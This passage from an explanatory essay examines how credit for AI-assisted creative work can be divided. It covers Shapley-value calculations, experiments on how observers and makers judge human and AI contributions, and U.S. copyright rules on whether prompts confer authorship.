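Her credit ranges from 1 point to 5.5 for the same poem made in the same way. Choosing between these rows requires a judgement about what is fair to compare, which can't be derived from the formula. The first row is based on what each party *could* have done, and the others on what *would* have happened. For someone who never writes poems, even the question of what they could have done may have no sensible answer.

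The score for the case with neither person nor model can matter as much. In Shiiku's experiment, that case is the starting story everybody was given, about a man locked out by a cat playing with his key. The people's Shapley value is about 0.1 if raters would have given that story 1 out of 5, but about −0.4 if they would have given it 2, in which case the people count as having lowered the rating.

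The result also depends on how many parties are counted. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) proposes dividing profits between the developers of a model and the people who supplied its training data, and *AME* (2026) extends the idea to several kinds of contributor at different stages. Suppose the station poem's model counts as two parties, the developer and the writers of the training data, and neither could produce a poem without the other. The two-point deduction for overlap is now split among three parties instead of two, so the curator's value rises from 3 to about 3.3, though nothing about the poem or her work has changed. The calculation also gets much longer as parties are added, since ten parties can join in more than 3.6 million orders.

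Average effects don't settle the credit for one work either. *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025) reports raters' scores for 150 captioned memes by people alone, 150 by people with GPT-4o and 150 by GPT-4o alone. The model's memes scored best on average for humour, creativity and shareability, but most of the four funniest were by people alone, and the four most creative were split between people alone and people with the model. Someone who made one of those could reasonably object to being denied credit on the grounds that the average participant added nothing.

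The station poem has the same problem. The printed poem scored 0.9 for value, 0.37 above the panel's average draft. But if the curator had taken the first poem that came back, its value might have been anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Her contribution was therefore somewhere between nothing and 0.7, because there is no fact about which draft she would have got.

Finally, the four scores usually come from a panel of judges, and scoring a different quality can reverse the result. In the chains Li and colleagues ran, human revisers lowered the stories' creativity rating but roughly doubled their diversity, compared with the all-AI chains. The difference the person makes is therefore negative on one measure and positive on the other. Diversity also belongs to a set of stories, so nobody can assign a share of it to one reviser's story without knowing what all the others wrote.

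## How do other people divide the credit?

Experimenters can tell people how a work was made and ask them to divide the credit, money or blame. A panel scoring the station poem doesn't have to decide who deserves recognition, but newsletter readers would make a similar judgment if they learned that a chatbot had drafted it. People can consider anything they know about, including choices and aims that a word count misses, but their answers also depend on how someone describes the process.

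### The portrait at Christie's

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait from a machine-learning model, for $432,500. It had expected about $10,000. Its publicity described the picture as "not the product of a human mind".

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists the people this description left out. Obvious, a Parisian art collective, chose, printed, marketed and sold the image, and received all the money. The model was trained on paintings by Renaissance masters from an online collection. Ian Goodfellow invented that type of model, and three other researchers developed the version that produced the picture. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, had posted code online for making Renaissance-style images, which Obvious apparently needed to change only slightly.

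Epstein and colleagues wanted to know how the public would have shared it out. They wrote a simplified version of the story with four human roles:

- the *artist*, who takes the pictures and the learning algorithm and produces a trained model
- the *curator*, who selects the final picture and brings it to auction
- the *technologist*, who created the learning algorithm
- the *crowd*, whose work produced the pictures the model learned from

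Participants rated how responsible the AI and each of these people were. They also divided $400,000 among the four people. For some participants the money was an award, because the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and for others it was a fine, because the picture broke copyright law. On both measures, participants put the artist first, then the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

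This is unusual evidence about selection because it separates the person who chose the picture from the people who made the choice possible. The person who chose and sold it earned more than the people who invented the algorithm. But the station curator doesn't quite fit either of the top two roles. She chose and published a poem, much as the study's curator chose and sold a picture, but she didn't train a model, and her short prompt was a much smaller contribution than the artist's. The study also doesn't show how much of the curator's reward was for choosing well and how much was for getting the picture to auction.

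### Tool or agent

Participants also answered four questions about how human-like the AI seemed. Those whose human-likeness scores were above the median gave the AI an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 for those below. They also held the technologist and the crowd more responsible, but not the artist, so the artist's share of the total was smaller.

People who see AI as human-like may differ in other ways, so Epstein and colleagues ran a second experiment that varied how the AI was described. One group read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and the other read about an AI artist that acted on its own. The table shows how much the second description shifted people's answers, in standard deviations. These figures are approximate because I calculated them from the study's test statistics, assuming two groups of about 160 people.

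| | Change in responsibility | Change in money |
|---|---|---|
| AI | +0.29 | not included |
| Artist | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Technologist | +0.35 | +0.49 |
| Curator | no clear change | no clear change |
| Crowd | no clear change | no clear change |

If the public had divided the money, then, the publicity that helped to sell the portrait would probably have weakened Obvious's claim to it.

Both of these sentences about the station poem are true:

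- "The curator used a chatbot to draft a poem, chose the best of 64 versions and rewrote two lines."
- "A chatbot wrote 64 poems, and the curator picked one and changed two lines."

The experiment suggests that readers of the first would give her more credit, at least for the part of her work that resembles the artist's. Her credit for choosing might change less, perhaps because somebody has to choose the picture whether the AI is a tool or an artist.

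However, the two descriptions in the experiment differed in more than wording. The AI in the second one also made decisions by itself, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether this behaviour or the human-like language changed people's answers. If the behaviour did, people were responding sensibly to different facts. A cleaner test would change only the wording, as the two sentences about the poem do.

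### A colleague or a machine

Researchers can also test whether people judge the contribution or the contributor by keeping the contribution the same and changing who made it. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 of their fellow employees at IBM. They asked 77 to imagine writing something for work with an AI system and 78 to imagine writing it with a human colleague. Respondents then rated who the author would be if this partner had made various contributions, on a scale from −3 (the respondent is the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

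| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Revised the tone and style | −1.83 | −1.45 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote as much as the respondent | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turned the respondent's notes into a text | −0.04 | +0.17 |
| Wrote most of it | +0.59 | +1.19 |
| Wrote all of it | +2.05 | +2.70 |

The AI received less credit than a human colleague in every row, although the gaps for new ideas and for working from notes could be due to chance. In several cases the gap changed the kind of credit. For example, an AI that wrote half the text was considered a secondary author rather than an equal one, as a colleague would be.

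Partners also received more credit for content, such as ideas, than for form, such as clearer sentences. This is consistent with *Who Shaped What?* (2026), which concludes from earlier research that people don't judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone. The finding suggests that the station curator would get less credit for rewriting her two lines in plainer language than for changing their content.

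Initiative also affected the scores. An AI that wrote a complete text on request scored 1.85, compared with 2.48 for an AI that wrote one without being asked and 2.47 for a colleague who wrote one on request. So respondents kept some of the credit for asking a machine, but much less for asking a person.

Some of the reasons respondents gave would not justify this. One respondent said the AI would not have written the article "without my drive in the process", but anybody who commissions an article from a colleague could say the same. Other reasons apply only to machines. A reader can write to a human author with questions, and several respondents gave weight to human effort, which a model's output doesn't take.

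On this scale the chosen poem comes closest to "wrote most of it", where the AI's score of 0.59 would make the model the primary author and the curator the secondary one. If she had printed the first poem that came back, the nearest case would be the complete text on request, where the score of 1.85 would earn her only an acknowledgement. The scale rightly gives her more credit for the chosen poem, but it does so because of the lines she wrote. The survey did not vary how many drafts the person had read or rejected.

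Respondents mentioned selection only in their comments. One thought an AI could not be an equal author if its work needed human review or curation. Another gave a complete set of rules: the AI gets at most half the authorship when a person directs and reviews its work, it becomes the primary author if nobody reviews it, and a person who only suggested the topic gets an acknowledgement. Under these rules, the station curator gets at least half, which is more than in the average ratings.

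All these scores probably favour the person, because the survey asked respondents to imagine the work as their own. Even when the partner had written as much as the respondent, the average score across both kinds of partner was −0.41 instead of zero. Respondents were partly judging as makers, and makers' ratings of their own share have separate problems.

### When the helper loses credit, who gets it?

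On a single scale like this one, every point the AI loses goes to the person. Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024) avoided that in *Can ChatGPT be an author?* by asking about the writer and the assistant separately. They told 602 people about someone who wrote a short novel with a low, medium or high degree of help, from either a person or an AI. The more help the writer had, the less people saw them as the novel's author and creator, or as responsible for it. Whether the help came from a person or an AI made no difference to the writer's ratings, but people rated a human assistant higher than an AI that gave the same help.

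So people give less credit in total when an AI replaces a human assistant. Suppose they rate the author at 60 out of 100 in both cases, a human assistant at 50 and an AI assistant at 30. The author's share of the total is then 60/110, or 55%, with human help and 60/90, or 67%, with AI help. The share is 12 points higher with AI help, although the author's rating is the same. Anyone who converts ratings like these into percentages should therefore publish the ratings too.

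According to UW Tacoma's *Who Made This?*, Arthur Jago and Glenn Carroll found that people gave a producer more credit for work done with an algorithm's help than for work done with identical help from a person. Their research covered painting and several kinds of work outside the arts. They think this is because people assume an algorithm needs more supervision than a human assistant does.

If they are right, readers would credit the station curator partly for supervision they imagine. She did read 64 poems, but someone who printed the first poem would benefit from the same assumption. Formosa and colleagues' participants may have had less to imagine, because the story told them how much help the author had received. That could explain why they didn't favour the author with an AI assistant, although the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways.

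Admitting to AI help can still reduce a writer's credit. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), people attributed less ownership to writers who had used AI only for editing than to writers they knew had worked without it. A curator who is open about using a chatbot would probably get less credit than a poet who worked alone, but perhaps more than someone who admitted to using a ghostwriter. Formosa and colleagues' participants also thought it more important to disclose human help than AI help.

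### Credit and blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that using AI should lower the credit a person gets but not the blame. They reason that credit depends on things like effort and skill, which a generator can make unnecessary, while blame needs only carelessness.

Some of the same researchers tested this with 1,802 people in four countries. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) told participants about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin had written the post by hand, with an ordinary language model, or with a personalised model further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

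The table shows how the average rating changed when Robin used a model instead of writing by hand.

| | Credit, ordinary model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, ordinary model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

The ordinary model clearly reduced credit in all three countries. The United Kingdom was the only country with a clear change in blame, which rose for both models. The American and Chinese results therefore fit the theory, while the British results go beyond it. Singapore is missing from the table because a programming error spoiled the comparison with writing by hand.

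Participants in every country also gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. We can learn little about AI from this difference, because it appeared even when Robin had written the post by hand. Earp and colleagues warn against comparing credit and blame directly, since people rated them on different scales. The changes in the table are better evidence about AI.

Robin did the same things on the day with either model, but the personalised one earned Robin between 14 and 18 more points of credit in the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore. In China the difference was about five points and could be chance. Participants explained that the personalised model had learned from Robin's own work. So if the station curator had used a model trained on 20 years of her own poems, readers might credit her for those poems as well as for her prompt. Most measures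 of her share would leave this out because they take the trained model as given.

Earp and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the credit people gave for writing with the personalised model and for writing by hand. But estimated credit was lower with the model in all three countries, so there may still be a small penalty for using it.

Robin only skimmed the post, which probably lowered the credit Robin received. No version of the story had Robin read 64 drafts and reject 63, so the experiment can't show whether careful selection would restore the points Robin lost by using an ordinary model.

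Cao thinks the asymmetry leaves users "losing on both sides", because they get all the responsibility and only part of the credit. The complaint seems more reasonable for a curator who worked at the poem than for someone like Robin, who skimmed and may deserve the low credit.

### Professionals as judges

Members of the public may not know what the work involves. In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues (2026) instead asked nine creative professionals, nearly all with more than 25 years' experience, to judge 120 accounts of AI use. The accounts came from interviews, published by the AI company Anthropic, in which people in similar fields described how they used AI. For each account, a judge set one slider for the AI's share of the ideation, meaning the path from first idea to finished work, and another for its share of the authorship.

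The AI's average share was 32 for ideation and 24 for authorship, but scores varied widely, and in a quarter of the accounts it got 40 or more for authorship. The judges seem to have been more willing to credit an AI with ideas than to call it an author. *The Ethics of Generative AI* notes a similar tension among philosophers, some of whom deny that a model can be an author but suggest co-authorship, a role that people have also reserved for humans.

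Some of the variation came from the judges' rules. The design judge gave every AI zero for authorship because the law doesn't allow an AI to be an author, but legal authorship is a different question from creative credit. The music judge considered lyrics more a part of a song than its title, and so was harder on people who used AI for lyrics.

One account came from a freelance photographer whose client wanted red trim and an embroidered heart added to a picture of a dress. The photographer added them with Photoshop's AI tools after adjusting the prompts. The judge put the AI's share at 90% for both ideation and authorship. But the trim and the heart were the client's idea, and the photographer had to get them right, so it's hard to see how the AI could have supplied 90% of the ideation. The judge may have been scoring how much of the picture editing the AI did.

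Vintar and colleagues say that most of the judges found the task difficult because they had no access to the works or to the people who made them. Each field had only one judge, so we can't know whether two photographers would have agreed about the dress.

Attitudes to authorship don't seem to change quickly. UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* describes an international survey from 2017–18 that was repeated in 2024–25. The results changed only slightly, even though ChatGPT appeared between the two rounds. Many respondents still linked authorship to being human and creating something on purpose, but their answers changed when they learned more about how a particular text had been produced.

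### What do these judgments measure?

These experiments measure what credit people will accept, given a particular description. This helps the newsletter's editor, who may want to know whether readers would object to the curator's name under the poem. The experiments also solve the problem of the four histories, because observers who learn which history took place can give different answers for the same text.

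But the person who describes the process has a lot of influence over the result, and that person is often the one who wants the credit. It would help to know how large the effect of wording is compared with the effect of what the curator did. The newsletter could find out by giving each reader one of six short descriptions and asking how many of 100 points the curator deserves. The averages might look like this:

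| What the curator did | "She used a chatbot" | "A chatbot wrote it" |
|---|---|---|
| Printed the first poem | 30 | 15 |
| Picked one of 64 | 45 | 35 |
| Picked one of 64 and rewrote two lines | 60 | 50 |

In this invented example, the wording moves her credit by 10 to 15 points. Choosing adds 15 or 20 points, and editing adds 15 under either wording. The exact figure of 60 or 50 is therefore not very reliable, but it would be fair to say that readers value her choosing about as much as her editing. None of the experiments above can support that conclusion about a curator, because none varied selection separately from the rest of the person's work.

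Readers would also need a way to tell whether she chose well, so the experimenter could show them a few of the rejected poems. Doshi and Hauser ordered their questions sensibly in their experiment on short stories. Evaluators rated each story before learning whether its writer had used AI, so that knowledge could not affect their ratings. Only then did they divide the ownership and some hypothetical profits between the writer and the AI.

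The two teaching assistants who used CoTrace found that better information wouldn't settle everything. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) similarly argues that a record of who contributed what cannot determine whether a contribution should reduce professional credit.

### Credit as a social practice

One response is that credit is something people give one another, like a title, so it depends on what they think in a way that the number of words in a poem does not. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether readers have got the curator's credit right, because there is no true figure apart from their judgments. We can only find out what people think she deserves.

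The simple version of this view, that credit is whatever people give, has trouble with mistakes. Someone who admired *Edmond de Belamy* in 2018 without having heard of Robbie Barrat could not have given him any credit, and would probably want to reconsider after learning about his code. A whole community can also be wrong. Vintar and colleagues mention research on scientists who lost credit to colleagues because of their status or sex. On the simple view, those scientists would have had no grounds for complaint.

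A better version appeals to *considered* judgment, meaning what people would conclude once they knew the facts and had thought about them. The neglected scientists had grounds to complain because their colleagues accepted that credit should go to whoever did the work but weren't following that rule. The same test applies to several of the results above. A reader who gave the station curator 60 points under one wording and 50 under the other would presumably agree, on seeing both, that the same work can't deserve two different amounts. The IBM employee who claimed credit for setting an AI to work would have to decide whether to claim credit for setting a colleague to work too.

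Cao's requirement that an author be able to defend the work is also a social standard, but it demands more than a poll does. Readers could ask the curator why she preferred this poem and what was wrong with the two lines, and her answers could rightly raise or lower their opinion of her. Participants in the experiments read a few sentences about a stranger and could not ask questions.

I find the appeal to considered judgment mostly convincing, but the other measures are still useful. People need some idea of what the curator contributed before they can reach a considered view, and they can get it from a record of the process or a comparison with poems the curator didn't pick. Those measures can't show how much choosing should count compared with writing.

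Some disagreements may persist even after careful thought, because one reader might care about effort and another about the result without either being confused. Epstein and colleagues say that their findings show what people think about accountability, and that public opinion should not translate directly into policy. An editor who has to pay the curator could avoid part of the problem by agreeing on terms with her before she opens the chatbot, when neither of them knows how much of the poem she will rewrite.

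## How do makers judge their own share?

The experiments on credit mostly asked people to judge a work from a few sentences about how it was made, whereas the maker saw the whole process. The curator of the station poem knows which of the 64 poems she nearly picked and what bothered her about the two lines she rewrote. But she also has more at stake than any reader, and she may remember that afternoon's work less well than she thinks.

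### Feeling that it's mine, and signing it

*Psychological ownership* is the feeling that a work is one's own. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes it as independent of legal ownership, so the curator could feel that the poem was hers even if her contract gave it to the newsletter. The idea comes from research on organisations by Jon Pierce and colleagues, who held that the feeling grows as people control a thing, get to know it well and put something of themselves into it.

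Claiming authorship is a public act, and people will do it without having the feeling. In July 2022 Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to make four postcards from New York to a friend:

- one they wrote themselves
- one that GPT-3 had drafted, in which they could change up to 30 words
- one they picked from three GPT-3 drafts
- one GPT-3 draft that they had to take as it came

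The 30 participants posted each card on a blog-style website, where they could type anything in the author field. Then they marked whom each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI". They leaned towards the AI for all three kinds of AI card. But for each kind, only six or seven participants mentioned the AI in the author field, and most of the others signed with their own names. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

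The experiment separates choosing from editing, which makes it unusually relevant to the curator. Participants felt more in control, and more as if they had led the writing, when they could edit the draft than when they received a finished card. Picking one of three drafts didn't make them feel more in control than receiving one. Neither editing nor picking clearly made the card feel more like theirs. But with 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A pick from three drafts also carries at most 1.6 bits of information, compared with six for a pick from 64. And the cards described a trip that nobody had taken, so participants had little reason to feel attached to them.

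In December 2022 the same researchers gave 96 people a finished postcard and a list of possible authors that included the AI, and 71 credited it. The share crediting the AI rose from under a quarter in the previous experiment to about three-quarters. The two experiments had different participants, but the list probably explains much of the increase. An editor who wants to know whether a contributor used a chatbot should ask with a tick box, because the byline is poor evidence.

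Each of the 96 participants also received a card supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, and 79 credited Sasha. Participants felt slightly more ownership of the AI's card than of Sasha's, although both came from the same set of AI texts. So makers, like observers, give an AI less credit than a person for the same help.

These experiments date from before most people had used a chatbot, but the gap has also appeared in later research. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study by Wasi and colleagues in which people were willing to claim authorship of text they didn't feel they owned. Participants also felt less ownership of AI-assisted poems than of emails.

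### What makes the feeling stronger or weaker

Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe two recent jobs they had done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that didn't. The difference depended mostly on how much control they had over the process. Work they had only approved didn't feel like theirs, and one person wrote of being "in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". Work did feel like theirs when they had led it, gone through several versions or rewritten the result. Some said that bad outputs had helped, because disagreeing with a draft showed them what they wanted.

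Respondents were also less likely to say they definitely could have done a job without AI if it felt like theirs (42%) than if it didn't (63%). Two had long wanted to make illustrated books but couldn't draw, and they felt the finished pictures realised their own vision.

This conflicts with the counterfactual measures. When we assumed that the curator would have written nothing without the model, her value fell from 3 points to 1. By that reasoning, a writer who can't draw deserves less of the credit for an illustrated book than one who can, but she may well feel that more of the book is hers. Part of the explanation is that people use AI to write routine emails, which they could write themselves but don't care about. People's sense of ownership depends on how much a project matters to them as well as how much of it they did.

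Only 52 people finished the survey, and the sample skewed toward heavy AI users because the researchers recruited through their own networks, so the comments are more useful than the percentages.

Makers may also own parts of a piece in different senses. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) found that creative writers distinguish owning a piece's concept from owning its style, and that they care a lot about having the final say. The station curator had the final say and can claim as much of the concept as her short prompt supplied. The style is hers in two of the 12 lines.

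Feelings can also lower a maker's estimate. In three experiments with 651 people, *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) found that makers felt less authentic about their AI-assisted work than about work they had done alone. They also felt less connected to it, and felt more guilt, shame and disgust. Their sense that the assisted work held less of their love partly explained the loss of authenticity, even after the researchers controlled for effort, uniqueness, quality and price. A curator who feels guilty about using a chatbot might therefore give herself too little credit for reading 64 poems. Another might hide that she used one. One of Wei's respondents was proud of a piece of work but careful about admitting that AI had helped, because "there is a stigma".

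### What makers remember

Even an honest maker has to remember who did what. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested people's memory of this with 184 participants. Each person gave five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then a sentence explaining each of the 40 ideas. For half the problems, the ideas had to come from a chatbot, and for half the ideas, the sentence had to come from it too. People using the chatbot had to paste in its words and could only delete from them.

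About six days later, the researchers showed everyone their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, people judged separately whether the idea and the wording had been their own. Almost no one had expected a memory test. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
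|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Person | 38% | 79% |
| Person | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

In the second row, where people had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they did worse than chance at identifying whose idea it was, because they usually thought it had been theirs. Their average confidence was 80 out of 100, not much lower than the 85 they reported when they had done everything themselves. The people who felt surer in this row were, if anything, slightly more likely to be wrong.

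The errors also go the other way. In the third row, people credited the AI with more than a third of their own ideas, presumably because they remembered the AI's sentence. This row is closest to the station poem, since the curator wrote the brief and the model wrote most of the words. If the poem contains a detail from her prompt, she may later assume that the model thought of it.

Some of these errors cancel out. Suppose someone has ten ideas of each kind and remembers working on all 40. By the table's figures, she will claim about 16 of her own 20 ideas and about eight of the AI's 20. That makes 24 of 40, or 60%, when her true share is 50%. She has misattributed about 13 ideas, but her total is only four too high. The same calculation for sentences gives her 20 of 40, which is exactly right, although she has misattributed about six. A maker's estimate of her overall share may therefore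 be more accurate than her account of any particular line, at least when the two kinds of error are about equally common.

The tasks were short and people had spent little time with the ideas, so a poet may remember her own best line much better than participants remembered their ideas. Participants couldn't look anything up, whereas a curator can usually reopen the chat. But the chat shows only the part of her contribution that she told the chatbot. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that people should assume memory-based reports of AI use are unreliable, especially after time has passed.

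### Looking at the record together

The next step is to show makers a record of what they did and see whether they agree with it. *Who Shaped What?* reports such a study with 20 people at a large software company. Each edited two photographs to give them a particular mood. For one, they decided what to change and the AI made the changes. For the other, a system called Roop suggested changes, and they could accept, reject or redirect its suggestions or ask for their own changes.

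After each picture, participants rated their part in the creative decisions on a seven-point scale. Fourteen of the 20 rated it lower when the AI had suggested what to edit, four rated it higher and two rated it the same. The median rating fell from 5 to 4. The size of this drop is uncertain because it only just reached statistical significance and the pictures and moods also differed between the two tasks. Its direction agrees with what Wei's respondents said about being in charge.

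Participants then circled the parts of the Roop picture that they thought were mainly theirs, mainly the AI's or shared. They did this before seeing Roop's own map, which coloured each region by how much they had interacted with it. For each region, Roop added up the messages they had sent, the options they had previewed and their requests for similar options, plus a point each for rejecting and for applying a suggestion. It then coloured the regions by rank, so if a picture had only two regions, with five and six points, they would appear at opposite ends of the colour scale. Any region that a participant had selected by hand, with an instruction about what to change, was automatically ranked at the top.

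Eleven participants divided the credit within a single edit, crediting themselves for deciding what to add and the AI for how it looked. "I wanted zombies," one said. "I didn't know what specific kind of zombies." The map credited the zombies to that participant because a person had requested them. A more detailed map wouldn't have helped, because the same edit contained both the person's decision and the AI's.

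The same amount of activity could also lead people to opposite judgments of their share. Two participants each struggled with the AI over part of a street scene. One kept redirecting it, felt that this was "doing the heavy lifting", and considered the result more of a human achievement. The other gave up, told the AI in effect that it had won, and credited it with the road. Their logs would look much alike, but both judged their effort by whether it had got them what they intended, which a count of messages cannot show.

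These interviews are the best evidence that makers know something a record leaves out. But the researchers couldn't check whether people had these intentions while editing or worked them out during the interview. The AI's suggestions also shape intentions. One participant asked for yellow boots after the AI had produced a yellow dress, and counted the boots as a personal decision while admitting that the colour came from the dress, though a reader might reasonably call that decision shared.

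Looking through the history did lead six people to reconsider what they had contributed. One had circled the buildings as mostly the AI's, but changed them to shared after finding opinions they had expressed about how the buildings should look. The participant who gave up on the road also found a request they had forgotten, but still thought the road was the AI's. Makers can remember more of what they did without changing their minds about credit, and a measure that tests only whether makers agree with its score can't distinguish the two.

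### Artists and percentages

In *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece*, Jovanovska, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) presented a mock-up of ArtSplit, a system that would watch someone make a picture with an image generator and divide the ownership between the person and the generator as percentages. The researchers made up the percentages to provoke discussion. Five people watched videos of the mock-up: three academic artists with at least 22 years' experience and two content creators with between four and 11.

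| What the artist does in the video | Artist | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a prompt and refines the picture | 45% | 55% |
| Writes a prompt and uploads reference pictures | 55% | 45% |
| Does all three | 55% | 45% |

The last two rows bothered the content creators because the artist who also refined the picture did more work for the same share. They thought the artist should generally get more, and one wanted at least 70% for an artist who had supplied earlier work of their own. They didn't object to the idea of a percentage, though one decided it must measure contribution and not ownership.

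The academic artists doubted that any percentage could be right. One compared the generator to a die. The right picture may come up on the first roll or only after many, but the AI hasn't worked harder in the second case. Another asked why a prompt should count as 20% of the work and not 30%. The third objected to dividing the process into steps at all, because the concept keeps changing until the work is finished and no single step contains it.

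Four of the five thought that whoever had the concept owned the work. The third academic artist compared this to a factory owner who claims the product because the machines and the idea are his, although the workers have the calloused hands. The comparison is awkward for artists who use generators, because generators are trained on other artists' pictures. One of the four also suggested giving those artists 25% to 30%, which would make them a third party to the split.

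Jovanovska and colleagues saw that a score like this would tempt people to do more work just to raise it. Their participants said they wouldn't, and that if the first picture were exactly what they wanted, they would stop there and ignore their low share. However, none of them had money at stake.

The researchers were more worried about their influence on the content creators, who had never thought about whether artistic contribution could be measured. After an interview with people who looked like scientists, the creators seemed to believe that it could. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the people who raised or lowered their ratings after seeing CoTrace's scores may have been similarly impressed by a number. Anyone who wants a maker's own judgement should collect it before showing her a score.

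These interviews show that people can accept the idea of a share and still reject every way of calculating it, but five participants are too few to establish how common any of the views are.

### The parts that painters keep

What people do is sometimes better evidence than what they say about it. In *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) held yearly interviews from 2021 to 2025 with 17 Chinese digital painters, 13 of whom took part in all five years. Most of the painters were professionals in fields such as game art and publishing.

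In 2021 many makers treated image generators as toys. By 2022, with AI pictures all over social media, they were calling the results soulless and worrying about what a signature would mean if nobody could tell AI pictures from human ones. Over the next two years several of them began to use generators for particular jobs, including backgrounds, colour schemes, reference pictures and rough sketches for clients. They still chose, corrected and delivered the final picture. Professionals felt more pressure than hobbyists to use generators, because their colleagues and clients had started to expect faster work.

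By 2025 some makers had drawn firm lines between their own work and the AI's. One always sketches by hand, lets the AI lay down the base colours, then corrects them and does all the finishing. Another uses AI for backgrounds and layout but never for a character's face, "where everything lives", because letting the AI design it would feel like approving someone else's work. Others couldn't find such a line. A design student who had spent years learning composition and colour could no longer say what was left to contribute.

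The painter who draws the face herself and leaves the rest to the AI evidently thinks the face matters far more than the background. If the face covers 5% of the picture, a pixel count would give her only 5% of the credit. Her choice is more convincing evidence of how she weights the parts than a slider setting, because she could have saved time by letting the AI draw the face. A researcher could ask makers which single part they would refuse to delegate, even for a faster result, and then check whether they do keep it.

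Still, people don't always keep the part that matters most to the work. The painter who sketches by hand delegated the base colours partly because colouring had always been a weak point. Professionals may also give up a task because of a deadline. The tasks people kept also changed within a few years, so a painter's answer in 2022 about which jobs were essentially hers might have changed by 2024. The interviews end in 2025, before the current generation of image models.

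### Checking a maker's account

The newsletter's editor could ask the station curator what she did and compare her answers with the saved chat and both versions of the two lines.

| What she says | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| "I asked for a poem about the closed station." | Her prompt confirms it. |
| "The passengers on platform three were my idea." | They were already in the model's draft. |
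| "I rewrote two lines." | The two versions confirm it. |
| "They were too fancy for our readers." | The old lines are fancier, but her reason isn't there. |
| "I nearly picked another one, but it was too cheerful." | Nothing. |

The second answer is probably an honest mistake of the kind Zindulka and colleagues found. The editor can correct it and still trust her other answers, though with more care. No one else can confirm the last two answers, which explain her choices, but her earlier email to the editor or her next few picks might support them.

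The editor also has to decide how to treat reasons that no evidence supports. Accepting them all would reward a curator for keeping poor records, since a sparse log contradicts very little. Under a stricter rule, her reasons could explain actions in the log but not add new ones. She could say why she rewrote the two lines, and the editor might then value them more highly, but she would get no credit for a third line that she worked out on a walk and decided not to use.

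## How much human input does copyright require?

The newsletter's editor can believe most of the curator's account and leave the rest open, but a copyright office has to decide whether the law protects a work and which parts of it. Officials have now done this for thousands of works made partly with AI. Their decisions show which human acts count and what proof people must provide.

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, such as the particular words of a poem, but not the idea itself. A poet may write about a closed railway station even if another poet already has, but may not copy the other poet's lines.

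In the United States the expression must also be original, meaning that the author made it and that it shows at least a little creativity. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Feist* (1991), a case about telephone directories, and rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory that hard work alone earns protection.

### Why prompts don't count

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concluded that prompts alone don't make someone the author of the output, at least with the technology available at the time. It drew on older disputes over commissioned work. In one, the court held that a woman who told programmers what her employer's software should do wasn't an author of it. In another, a man who gave a printer exact directions for combining a set of maps was the author, because the printer only had to carry them out.

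The legal question is how much the person leaves to whoever does the work. If the curator dictated a line and the model copied it out, the model would be in the printer's position. When she asks for a poem about the station, the model's position is much closer to that of the programmers.

The Office tested this with a long prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The generator produced the cat and the pipe but left out the detailed wood the prompt specified. It also determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat.

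The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over an AI-generated picture, gives a similar example about poetry. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.

Sending more prompts doesn't strengthen a copyright claim. The U.S. Copyright Office compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the person more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them. The time it takes is irrelevant because the Supreme Court held in *Feist* that effort alone does not earn copyright protection.

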